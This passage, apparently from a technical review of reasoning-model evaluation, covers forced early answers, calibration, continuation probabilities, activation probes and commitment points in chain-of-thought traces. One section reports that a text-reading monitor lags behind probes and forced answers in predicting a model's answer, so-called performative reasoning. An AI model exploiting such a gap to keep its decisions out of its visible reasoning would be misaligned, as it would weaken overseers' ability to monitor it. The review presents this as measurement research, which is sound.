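|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond, low | 55.9 / 41.4 | 5.73 / 1.40 | 0.88 / 0.72 | 36.0 / 0.2 |
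| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond, medium | 64.9 / 47.5 | 5.80 / 1.75 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 34.6 / 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro, low | 64.2 / 43.3 | 5.31 / 1.86 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 32.3 / 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro, medium | 72.4 / 54.4 | 5.08 / 2.33 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 27.4 / 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond, low | 65.0 / 41.4 | 8.87 / 3.35 | 0.70 / 1.01 | 34.8 / 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond, medium | 68.5 / 44.9 | 8.46 / 3.29 | 0.63 / 0.96 | 31.5 / 8.6 |
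| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro, low | 75.5 / 49.2 | 6.22 / 2.97 | 0.49 / 0.81 | 24.5 / 8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro, medium | 79.1 / 54.9 | 5.62 / 3.20 | 0.42 / 0.76 | 20.9 / 11.7 |

Truncated traces had the lower log loss in all eight comparisons, while finished traces were more accurate in all eight and had the better Brier score in seven. The two scores disagree because of the finished traces' confident errors. The median log loss of a finished trace was 0.000, so the correct option typically had a probability close to 1. But when the finished answer was wrong, the correct option had a probability below 0.0001 in 80% to 100% of cases. For gpt-oss-120b, the average log loss on wrong answers was about 25 to 27, equivalent to a probability of roughly one in a hundred billion or less.

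Carlon and colleagues conclude that stopping earlier doesn't uniformly improve probabilities, but in this comparison the model ended the shorter traces itself. Most of the extreme errors are in these finished traces, and cutting a trace off before it finished greatly reduced these errors. This fits the account of saturation given earlier, in which the model copies the conclusion in a completed trace.

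Truncating the traces made the probabilities less extreme, but they still scored poorly. On GPQA Diamond at the low-effort length, the probabilities from gpt-oss-20b's truncated traces had a log loss of 1.40, about the same as giving each of the four options 25%. For gpt-oss-120b, truncated traces had a worse log loss than equal probabilities in all four rows, and a worse Brier score too on GPQA Diamond. The larger model often put too much probability on a wrong option even before it had finished reasoning.

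Qwen3-14B did the same. At 512 tokens on GPQA Diamond, about a ninth of its median trace length, unfinished traces had a log loss of 3.02 and a Brier score of 0.92, both worse than assigning equal probabilities to the options. On MMLU-Pro, the log loss of 4.35 was also worse than equal probabilities, but the Brier score of 0.86 was slightly better. For questions still unfinished at 2,048 tokens, the log losses were 2.74 and 3.81 respectively, still worse than equal probabilities. A format problem is unlikely to explain these results, because the answer letters had 93.8% to 99.5% of the total probability.

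The readings may still be useful even though their log loss is worse than that of equal probabilities. The forced answers were right far more often than chance. The poor log loss shows that the probabilities are on the wrong scale, and a ranking measure would have to show whether their order is useful. Raising the temperature far enough makes any reading's probabilities equal, so a temperature fitted for log loss would do at least as well as equal probabilities (1.39 or 2.30) on the data used to fit it. An early reading may therefore need the same kind of correction as a final one, fitted separately for each checkpoint because the degree of overconfidence changes along the trace.

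Comparing effort levels also changes two things at once, because a truncated high-effort trace differs from a finished low-effort one in both style and completeness. A cleaner test of saturation would cut one trace at several points and compute both scores at each point, including the end.

### What does the spread across the other options mean?

When a reading gives 0.50 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.20 to C, the whole distribution may not reflect the model's doubts after reading the trace. Chen and colleagues tested how much of such a distribution comes from the trace and how much from the model that reads it.

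The questions came from ChaosNLI, a dataset of items selected as likely to divide people, with 100 human labels per item. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to choose one of three labels for how two sentences are related. In the third, αNLI, the task is to choose the better of two explanations. Seven reasoning models wrote traces, and the researchers gave traces from one model to another. This produced a grid of average scores, with a row for each answering model and a column for each model that wrote the traces.

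An analysis of variance divides the differences between the cells of such a grid into a part associated with the answering model (the rows), a part associated with the trace (the columns), and a remainder. If every cell in a column has the same score, the trace accounts for all the variance. With full traces on MNLI, the trace accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy. The second score was Spearman's rank correlation between the model's ranking of the three labels and their ranking by popularity among people. The answering model accounted for 71.1% of the variance in this score on MNLI and 81.7% on SNLI.

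Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis at every tenth of the trace. The table shows the share of the variance associated with the trace.

| Part of the trace shown | MNLI, accuracy | MNLI, ranking | SNLI, accuracy | SNLI, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 32.4% | 13.0% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 14.5% | 33.2% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 16.8% | 43.9% | 6.3% |
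| 100% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 98.6% | 3.3% |

The trace came to dominate the model's choice of top answer mainly in its last few sentences, where it usually states a conclusion, but it never dominated how the model ranked the options. The paper's explanation is that a trace clearly indicates which option to choose but gives only weak evidence of how plausible the others are, so the model falls back on the preferences it already had.

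A wide distribution in the middle of the trace, where the spread looks most useful to an evaluator, may largely reflect how the answering model would have responded without any reasoning. Halfway through the trace on MNLI, the choice of model that wrote the trace had little effect on average accuracy, while the answering model accounted for 85.2% of the variance.

The problem is greatest for measures that use every option's probability, such as entropy. For example, a reading of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 has an entropy of 1.49 bits, while a reading of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 has an entropy of 1.23 bits, even though the top option is equally likely in both. If the split between the second and third options comes from the model's standing preferences, the difference in entropy has little to do with doubts raised by the trace.

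Comparing the checkpoint reading with the no-trace reading shows whether the trace has changed the model's preferences. If B was already one and a half times as likely as C before the reasoning, and the ratio is the same at the checkpoint, the trace hasn't shifted the preference between them. Subtracting the no-trace log-odds from the checkpoint log-odds measures the change. This is useful for studying the effect of the reasoning, but it may discard useful information for predicting errors, because a model's initial preferences can be informative too.

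The percentages are easy to overinterpret. They are shares of the variance between *average* scores, and that variance can be small. When models read their own full traces on MNLI, the average distance from the human distribution ranged only from 0.072 to 0.083, so even a large share of the variance in this measure can amount to a small difference in distance. The analysis would also miss a trace that swapped the second and third options on many individual questions if the swaps brought the model closer to people as often as they moved it away, because the average rank correlation would stay the same.

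The number of options also matters, because with three labels, only two orders remain once the trace has fixed the top one. On αNLI, which has two options, the top answer determines the ranking, and the trace accounted for 99.4% of the variance in both. Repeating the experiment on questions with ten options would be useful, because fixing the top answer would leave many more possible orders.

Chen and colleagues' method of turning logits into probabilities also affects another of their findings. They divided each option's logit by the sum of the logits instead of applying the softmax, to avoid changing the entropy. Suppose three options have logits of 20, 18 and 15.

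| Conversion | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| Logit divided by the sum | 0.377 | 0.340 | 0.283 |
| The same after adding 100 to each logit | 0.340 | 0.334 | 0.326 |

Dividing by the sum gives much flatter distributions than the softmax does, and the result depends on the general level of the logits, which doesn't affect the softmax. By this measure, the full trace brought the models closer to the human distributions in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, even though accuracy on MNLI fell in five of the seven models. This improvement doesn't show that saturated softmax probabilities match human disagreement, because the method doesn't produce probabilities like 0.999 from logits like these.

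The ranking result is safer because both conversions put the options in the same order here. Chen and colleagues also repeated the distributional-distance analysis with the softmax and report that the split between trace and model remained.

### Is the whole curve better than one point?

The probability at a single checkpoint doesn't show how it reached that value. Suppose two traces end in the same answer, with these invented probabilities for it along the way.

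| Trace | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.999 |

An evaluator who reads only the 50% or the 100% point can't tell these traces apart. The whole curve shows that support rises steadily in the first trace and keeps changing direction in the second. A predictor could use the curve's average height, its slope, its largest drop or the number of times the leading option changes.

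More readings don't bring a proportional gain, however, because they all come from the same trace. If ten readings each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + 9\rho}{10}$$

Averaging ten readings removes 90% of the variance if they are independent, but only 18% if their correlation is 0.8. If the model misread the question in its first sentence, all ten readings from that trace may share the mistake, and only another trace is likely to reveal it.

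In the stopped-runs study, the average log-odds of the correct option showed an effect that was too small to appear in the count of stable right answers. Carlon and colleagues read the probabilities of Qwen3-14B repeatedly over the first 512 tokens and averaged these log-odds. A prompt that announced a token limit raised the average by 0.17 on GPQA Diamond and 0.42 on MMLU-Pro, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. They also counted how often the forced answer was right at 256 tokens and stayed right through 512, but this count showed no clear change on either test.

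A higher average on the curve doesn't necessarily mean better probabilities. At the 512-token point on GPQA Diamond, the same prompt worsened the log loss of unfinished traces by 0.29. The two results come from different sets of readings, but both could occur in the same set. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on another, and a new prompt changes these to 0.99 and 0.05. The average log-odds rise from 0 to 0.83, because the gain on the first question is larger than the loss on the second. The average log loss also rises, from 1.20 to 1.50, because the first question's log loss was already close to zero and could fall only slightly, while the second's rises much more.

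Saturation can also affect an average over early readings if some traces finish within the averaging window. When Carlon and colleagues compared low or medium effort with high effort in gpt-oss, the average log-odds over the first 512 tokens were higher for the lower effort in all eight comparisons, by 0.83 to 4.22. This average carried each finished trace's last value forward, so a trace that ended at 200 tokens contributed its extreme final log-odds to the rest of the curve. In the first 128 tokens of traces that were still running in both conditions, the differences ranged from −0.10 to 0.53, and only two of the eight intervals excluded zero. Evaluators who want early information should exclude the full-trace reading from the summary, or at least report results with and without it.

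Counting changes in the leading option has its own weakness. Ballon and colleagues found that, on GPQA Diamond, the forced answer changed between the 90% and 100% checkpoints in 12.3% of Qwen3-14B's readings and 30.0% of gpt-oss-120b's. Some of these changes may reflect real reconsideration, but others may only mean that the model has matched its conclusion to the right letter, as in the planet question described earlier.

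### Other curves from the same trace

An evaluator can get another curve by computing the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position in the trace, without cutting the trace or forcing an answer. This takes less compute if the service returns the probabilities, and it also works for open-ended questions. But it measures uncertainty about the next token, which can differ a great deal from uncertainty about the answer.

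If a model has just written "The density is", and "about" and "roughly" each have a 50% chance of coming next, the next-token entropy is 1 bit, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. In the middle of a long multiplication, the model may be almost certain of each digit, yet its probabilities would still be split between three answers if it were forced to give one. Results for entropy curves therefore don't show whether answer probabilities at checkpoints are informative, or vice versa. Confidence scores that the model writes in its text, such as "I'm 80% sure", would form a third curve with its own errors.

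### The trace's length as a baseline

Any predictor that uses the whole trace should have to outperform trace length, which is easy to measure. Ballon and colleagues sorted traces into five groups by length and found that accuracy was higher for shorter traces in all five models and on both tests. They think this is because models reason for longer on questions they are less able to answer.

Carlon and colleagues report survival and accuracy figures at each token count. We can use them to estimate how good this baseline is by working out how often the *final* answer was right for traces that had finished by a given point and for those that hadn't. The last column is the AUROC of a score that is 1 for a finished trace and 0 for an unfinished one.

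| Model and test | Cut-off (tokens) | Finished, final answer right | Still running, final answer right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 2,048 | 79% | 41% | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 512 | 83% | 58% | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 512 | 88% | 62% | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 512 | 83% | 67% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | 2,048 | 85% | 56% | 0.61 |
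| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 2,048 | 80% | 70% | 0.56 |

A single yes-or-no fact about trace length gives an AUROC of roughly 0.70 in the best case, estimated from rounded percentages. The exact length would probably do somewhat better. An AUROC of 0.70 from a curve-based predictor on gpt-oss-20b might therefore reflect only the association between long traces and hard questions.

The risk that a curve only reflects trace length depends on where the evaluator cuts the trace. Cutting at fixed token counts reveals the length directly, because a short trace stops producing new readings early. Cutting at fixed percentages avoids this, but the curve may still show signs of a long trace, such as a flat stretch in the middle. In both cases, the evaluator can test whether the curve and length together predict better than length alone.

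A fair test would also include the best single checkpoint as a baseline. The evaluator should choose that checkpoint and fit the curve-based predictor's weights on one set of questions, then measure the AUROC of both on another. Otherwise the predictor with more adjustable parameters has an advantage that will disappear on new questions.

GPQA Diamond is small for comparing the two predictors. The first row of the table is based on 124 right and 74 wrong answers, so an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.77. The test could easily miss a real improvement of three or four points from using the whole curve. Comparing both predictors on the same questions reduces the uncertainty about their difference, especially if their scores are closely correlated, but MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, is a better basis for choosing between them.

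## Does a forced early answer show where the model was heading?

If an evaluator cuts a trace halfway and measures a probability of 0.35 for an option, that is the chance that the model would choose the option if forced to answer there. The chance that the model would choose it if allowed to finish reasoning, called the continuation probability, can be much higher or lower.

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24 − 9?", with the options 399, 408, 417 and 389. The evaluator cuts the trace just after the model writes "17 × 24 = 408". To answer immediately, the model has to subtract 9 without writing the step down, and the trace already contains 408, one of the wrong options. If allowed to continue, the model would write "408 − 9 = 399" nearly every time. The values below are invented.

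| Trace so far | Forced reading for 399 | Continuation probability of 399 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Up to "17 × 24 = 408" | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Up to "408 − 9 = 399" | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An evaluator would be wrong to read the 0.35 as doubt, because only a routine step was missing. Real models seem to work this way on arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues) examined models' internal states on controlled arithmetic problems and concluded that the models work out the answer during the chain of thought.

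A forced answer can also repeat a mistake that the model would have corrected with more reasoning. When Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models incorrect partial traces from a weaker one, the stronger models often backtracked successfully if they could continue reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they often repeated the weaker model's wrong answer.

### Why the continuation probability doesn't drift

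Let $c(y \mid r_{\le t})$ be the probability that a run on question $x$ ends in answer $y$ when the model continues from the first $t$ tokens of its trace. The model samples the next token $v$ at random and then continues from a prefix that is one token longer. Adding up over the possible next tokens gives

$$c(y \mid r_{\le t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, r_{\le t})\; c(y \mid r_{\le t}, v)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the possible next values, weighted by each token's probability, so the expected next value, given the prefix, equals the present value. Such a sequence is called a martingale. For example, if the next sentence has a 60% chance of raising the continuation probability to 0.9 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.4, the present value must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. A small rise can be very likely, as it is from 0.98, but only if a small chance of a large fall balances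 it.

When the trace is complete, only the answer remains to be sampled, so the continuation probability equals $p(y \mid x, r)$, the full-trace reading. If that reading is saturated, the continuation probability must approach 0 or 1 by the end, as it did in the earlier 70/30 example. A perfect forecast of the model's own answer should therefore end near 0 or 1, and it can take intermediate values only while the outcome is still open.

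The same property limits how much the continuation probability can move. Each change has an expected value of zero given the trace so far, so the expected squares of all the changes add up to the variance of the final value. If the final value is 0 or 1, that variance is $c_0(1-c_0)$, where $c_0$ is the starting value. It is 0.21 when $c_0 = 0.70$ and never exceeds 0.25, however long the trace is.

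Forced readings have no such limit. After $t$ tokens, the forced reading is $p(y \mid x, r_{\le t}, s)$, where $s$ is the closing suffix. After one more token $v$, it is $p(y \mid x, r_{\le t}, v, s)$. The suffix replaces text that the model would have written, so the two readings are conditioned on different texts, and the average of the later one need not equal the earlier one. In the arithmetic example, the forced reading for 399 is 0.35 after the multiplication, but almost every continuation raises it to 0.999 one step later, a rise that anyone who had seen a few such traces could have predicted.

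An evaluator can use the limit on movement to test saved readings. For an option fixed in advance, such as option A, they can square each change in its forced-answer probability between checkpoints, add up the squares along each trace, and average the totals over many traces. A single change from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.25 to a trace's total. If the average is well above 0.25, the forced readings can't be close to continuation probabilities.

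*Martingale Score* uses the same property, from Bayesian statistics, to detect belief entrenchment, where a model's later beliefs predictably move further towards what it already believed. With forced answers, a predictable change could also occur simply because the model hadn't finished its calculation.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can add up every possible continuation of a trace, so researchers sample some and count. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, do this for the correct answer $y^*$, and call its continuation probability the potential of the partial trace. With $N$ continuations that end in answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$, the estimate is the share that are correct:

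$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y^{(n)} = y^*\}$$

The estimate at each checkpoint comes from 128 continuations sampled at temperature 0.6. It describes the model at those settings and could differ at another temperature.

The standard error is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/N}$, which is large for a small number of continuations.

| True continuation probability | Standard error, 20 continuations | Standard error, 128 continuations |
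|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.009 |

With 20 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the estimate will usually fall between 0.28 and 0.72. Estimates near 0.5 at two checkpoints have to differ by about 0.31 before the difference can be distinguished from sampling noise. Even if all 20 continuations agree, the true value could be as low as 0.86, because a true value of 0.86 would produce 20 agreements 5% of the time.

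The method also requires generating many tokens. Bachmann and colleagues estimate the total at roughly $N$ times the number of checkpoints times half the length of the trace. In the earlier example of an 8,000-token trace with ten checkpoints, 20 continuations at each checkpoint would take about 800,000 generated tokens. The ten forced readings needed 200 extra tokens, and the model didn't have to generate any of them.

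Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among traces that end in the correct answer, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. This seems to contradict the absence of drift, but selecting the successful traces causes the rise. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next sentence takes it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. Over all runs, the average next value is still 0.5. Of the runs that end correctly, however, 80% passed through 0.8, so their average is 0.68. Among the failed runs, it is 0.32. In general, if $c_t$ is the present value and the variance is taken over the possible next tokens,

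$$\mathbb{E}[c_{t+1} \mid \text{correct ending}] = c_t + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c_{t+1})}{c_t}$$

The same selection contributes to the built-in rise, noted earlier, of curves that follow the model's eventual answer.

Because the proposition concerns an average, the potential can still fall during a single successful trace. Bachmann and colleagues examined successful traces on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, leaving out problems that a model always solved. They called a curve monotone if no step lowered the potential by more than 10 points. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the curves were monotone, and 5% to 41% had a drop of at least 30 points, which they attribute to approaches that look promising but fail.

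Some of the smaller drops are probably sampling noise. If a potential stayed at exactly 0.5 over 20 checkpoints, estimates from 128 continuations each would still fall by more than 10 points at least once in over half of cases. The monotone share was 15% and 36% for two Qwen3 reasoning models, and 15% and 17% for two Llama models without reasoning training, so results across the paper's six models don't consistently support its description of reasoning models as more erratic than others.

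An answer with a high continuation probability can still be wrong. Bachmann and colleagues also tracked the continuation probability of each trace's own final answer, right or wrong, and called this measure stability. In their examples from two Qwen2.5 models, the curves for right and wrong answers looked alike, and some traces were already very likely to end in a wrong answer from early on.

### Forced answers and continuations from the same traces

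In a 2025 forum post, Sosis measured both quantities on simple mathematics questions with three options, using five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no special training for reasoning. Each model wrote one trace at temperature zero. At the end of every sentence, Sosis sampled ten continuations at temperature 0.7 and, separately, cut the trace and added "The answer is" to get a forced answer.

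In all but the smallest model, when the original trace got a question right, nearly all the continuations did too, wherever they started. The forced answers, however, were hardly better 60% to 80% of the way through the trace than at the start. They improved sharply only at the end, where the trace usually stated the answer. As in the arithmetic example, the models could do the remaining steps reliably, but only by writing them down. None of them got more than half the questions right without reasoning, while four of the five got 79% to 88% right with it.

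When the original trace ended in a wrong answer, many of the larger models' continuations from its early sentences still reached the right one, while continuations from later sentences mostly repeated the mistake. An incorrect trace therefore often has a point before which the model could still have answered correctly, and resampling can locate that point to within a few sentences.

These were small, older models tested on easy questions, and an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of up to 0.16. A large reasoning model may do several of the missing steps internally, which would bring its forced answers closer to those its trace would reach if continued.

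### Does the interruption itself change the answer?

Part of the gap between a forced answer and the eventual one arises because the model has not finished reasoning. The interruption itself may also contribute, since an end-of-thinking token rarely appears in the middle of an argument in training.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted this token partway through traces and let the models write their answers freely. Sometimes the model kept reasoning after the token and later wrote a second end-of-thinking token. The researchers call this spurious termination. They chose the exit points with two published methods for saving tokens. DEER stops when a trial answer has high confidence, and DynaSoR stops when successive trial answers agree. The percentages are averages over five benchmarks, four of them in mathematics.

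| Model | Second end token, DEER | Second end token, DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, this never happened after the model wrote the end token itself. It was rare when the early exit removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but happened in about 40% of cases when the exit removed more than nine tenths, so early checkpoints are the most susceptible.

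The extra text looked like the reasoning that the exit had cut off. It tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67), and nearly all uses of "Wait" came before the second end token. On AIME problems with DEER, R1-Distill-14B typically wrote 4,674 tokens before that end token and 463 after it.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models attended too little to the inserted token, so they increased its weight in the attention calculation. R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning on 99 MATH-500 problems, and with the increased weight it still produced a second end token on only 19% of them. Accuracy on those 99 problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that the extra reasoning had been useful. On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the overall score hardly changed. Because the researchers sorted the problems by what happened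 in the first run, chance could explain part of both changes.

A checkpoint reading records only next-token probabilities, so the model can't continue reasoning. A tendency to continue could still show up as probability on words like "Wait", unless an answer prefix hides it. The low rates for Qwen3-14B are mildly reassuring for the checkpoint studies that used it. Koh and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss.

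In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue that partial reasoning can be worse than none. They measured how many tokens a model used on mathematics problems, then limited it to a fraction of that number. Limited to half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the AIME problems with a chain of thought and 53% when it had to answer directly. At 30% of its usual tokens, the figures were 7% and 47%. Grok 4.1 was the exception and still solved 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

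Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete chains mislead the models, but they imposed a token limit without then closing the trace and asking for an answer. They don't explain how they scored outputs that reached the limit before giving an answer. If they counted these as wrong, the 17% may mostly reflect missing answers. The percentages also fit a set of only 30 problems, where 53% would be 16 solved and 17% would be 5. Unfinished reasoning is unlikely to be harmful in general, because in the control tests described earlier, forced answers were better after part of the model's own trace than after random tokens.

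A pilot study in *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a checkpoint reading. As DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked on olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench, the researchers took a trial answer after each step on a separate branch, which left the trace itself undisturbed. They noted where consecutive trial answers first agreed. The trial answer at that point was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the answer the model gave after completing its trace.

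The 10.4-point gap means that the model would have changed at least a tenth of these answers, even though consecutive forced answers had agreed. Agreement between neighboring checkpoints is weak evidence of where a trace is heading, because both can come before the same necessary step. The pilot can't distinguish the effect of missing steps from any harm done by the interruption. It does suggest that some of the later text was unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues blocked the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after the agreement, the model wrote 19.9% fewer tokens from that point on and reached about the same final accuracy.

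### Reading the answer from inside the model

An evaluator can avoid interrupting the model by reading its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Boppana and colleagues compared this with forced answers and with the text of the trace, using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Their easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test that depends mainly on recall, and their harder ones came from GPQA Diamond.

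They used three instruments, each of which had to predict the model's final answer from part of its trace:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations. It learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines their activations and outputs a probability for each option.
- A forced answer, which they read as described earlier.
- A monitor, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text so far. Its instructions were to infer the model's likely answer without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

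On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the monitor needed much more text. On the harder questions, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer is well ahead of the monitor. They summarize this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy grows along the trace, with a value near 0 meaning that the two methods compared improve at the same rate.

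| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large in DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller in gpt-oss-120b, where the values for hard questions are about half those for easy ones. The measure compares rates of improvement, so it misses a constant lead. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the value would be 0. Part of the monitor's delay also comes from its instructions, which told it to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

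Neither the probe nor the forced answer was consistently earlier. When they disagreed near the start of a trace on the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answer was right more often than the probe. In gpt-oss-120b, the probe did better on the easier questions and the forced answer on the harder ones. The researchers had trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, so the probe's weaker result on GPQA Diamond may be a failure to transfer.

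In smaller models, forced answers were less reliable. Boppana and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest, the probe was far more accurate than the forced answer throughout the trace. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the two were about equally accurate in the first half of the trace, but the forced answers then became less accurate. The researchers suggest that ending the thinking abruptly puts these models in an unfamiliar situation, or that the forced answer depends too much on whatever the model is computing at that moment. The probe's accuracy didn't fall, so the information about the eventual answer was still there.

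### Is a readable answer a belief?

In principle, the probe comes closer to the continuation probability than a forced answer does. Its training pairs each partial trace with the answer that the full trace eventually gave. As with log-likelihood in pretraining, the probe scores best when it gives each answer its true probability, which here is the chance that the model ends on that answer. A perfect probe would therefore estimate the continuation probability without sampling. Boppana and colleagues didn't resample continuations, which they consider too computationally demanding for models of this size, so we don't know how close their probes came.

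A probe can also miss information that is present. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, another forum post, describes using probes to predict the correct answers to 500 two-option questions from Gemma-3-27B's activations at one token at a time. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. The post concludes that the model mainly computes its answer at the end.

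Boppana and colleagues' results cast doubt on that conclusion. In DeepSeek-R1, their single-token probe predicted the final answer only 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions, while the probe that combined tokens reached 88.0%. The information was spread over the trace, so a probe limited to one position usually couldn't recover it. The models and questions differed, so Gemma may still settle on an answer later than DeepSeek-R1 does.

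A probe could also make the opposite error and work out the answer itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. But no method can predict random labels for new questions, so this result doesn't show what a probe trained on real answers learned to do. On an easy question, such a probe may be able to predict the model's answer from the activations for the question and its options, even if the model hasn't reached that answer yet.

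Asking the model directly has a different weakness. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) cut traces and asked models how confident they were in the answer. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* objects that a model could recognize the audit and report a plausible number. The objection also applies to forced answers, since they are outputs too, but it applies less to probes.

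The probe and forced-answer results show that the final answer is often predictable long before the text reveals it. Boppana and colleagues stress that "performative" doesn't imply deception. They add that a model trained only for accuracy may benefit from continuing to reason when it is already confident, since it can still catch an error.

Once the probe reached 95% confidence, its leading option was nearly as accurate as the answer at the end of the trace. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at that point and taking the probe's choice as the answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

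The traces also contained signs of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Those traces had less than half as many moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization per step as the others. But such moments did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

Two traces show that high confidence partway through can mean different things. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave B more than 90% before the reasoning began, and the model then went through all four options three times without any change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in B also rose to 90% while the model was reasoning from the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and switched to C. An evaluator who had stopped both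 traces at 90% would have recorded B both times and could not have distinguished the two cases by the probability alone.

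## When do models settle on an answer, and where should the checkpoint go?

In the Python 3 trace, DeepSeek-R1 switched to its final answer only at step 38. On the "New World Order" question, its answer was clear before it started reasoning. The best place for a checkpoint depends on which pattern is more common. Four studies from 2026 used forced answers to find out when models settle, but they defined settling differently.

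### One trace, several commitment points

The invented trace below ends in B. The table shows the forced answer at each point and its probability.

| Share of trace | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | B | C | C | B | B | B | C | B | B | B |
| Its probability | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

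*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first forced answer that matches the final one. Here that happens at 10%, even though the forced answer goes back to C right afterwards.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* places the boundary at the sentence where confidence rises most. The main text defines confidence as the probability of the likeliest answer, which puts the boundary at 50%, where that probability jumps from 0.60 to 0.95. The appendix instead describes confidence as the probability of the final answer's first token, which would put the boundary at 80%, where the probability of B rises from at most 0.30 to 0.95.

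Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force an answer after every sentence and look for the last change. In this trace it's at 80%, where the answer changes back after a single C at 70%. They also report a smoothed version where a new answer counts only after it has lasted for several sentences. Requiring it to last for two readings here would move the last change to 50%. Smoothing removes momentary flips, but it would also remove a real correction in the trace's final sentence.

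*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) uses this report's definition of commitment, the point after which every forced answer equals the final one, but Lorup forces an answer only every 2,048 tokens. In the invented trace, readings at 30%, 60% and 90% would give C, B and B, which would put the commitment point at 60% and miss the C at 70%.

### Where commitment falls

The table converts the studies' results to one scale, the share of a trace's tokens that come after the point each study located.

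| Study | Models | Tasks | Tokens after the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters | Mathematics and science | 41–52% |
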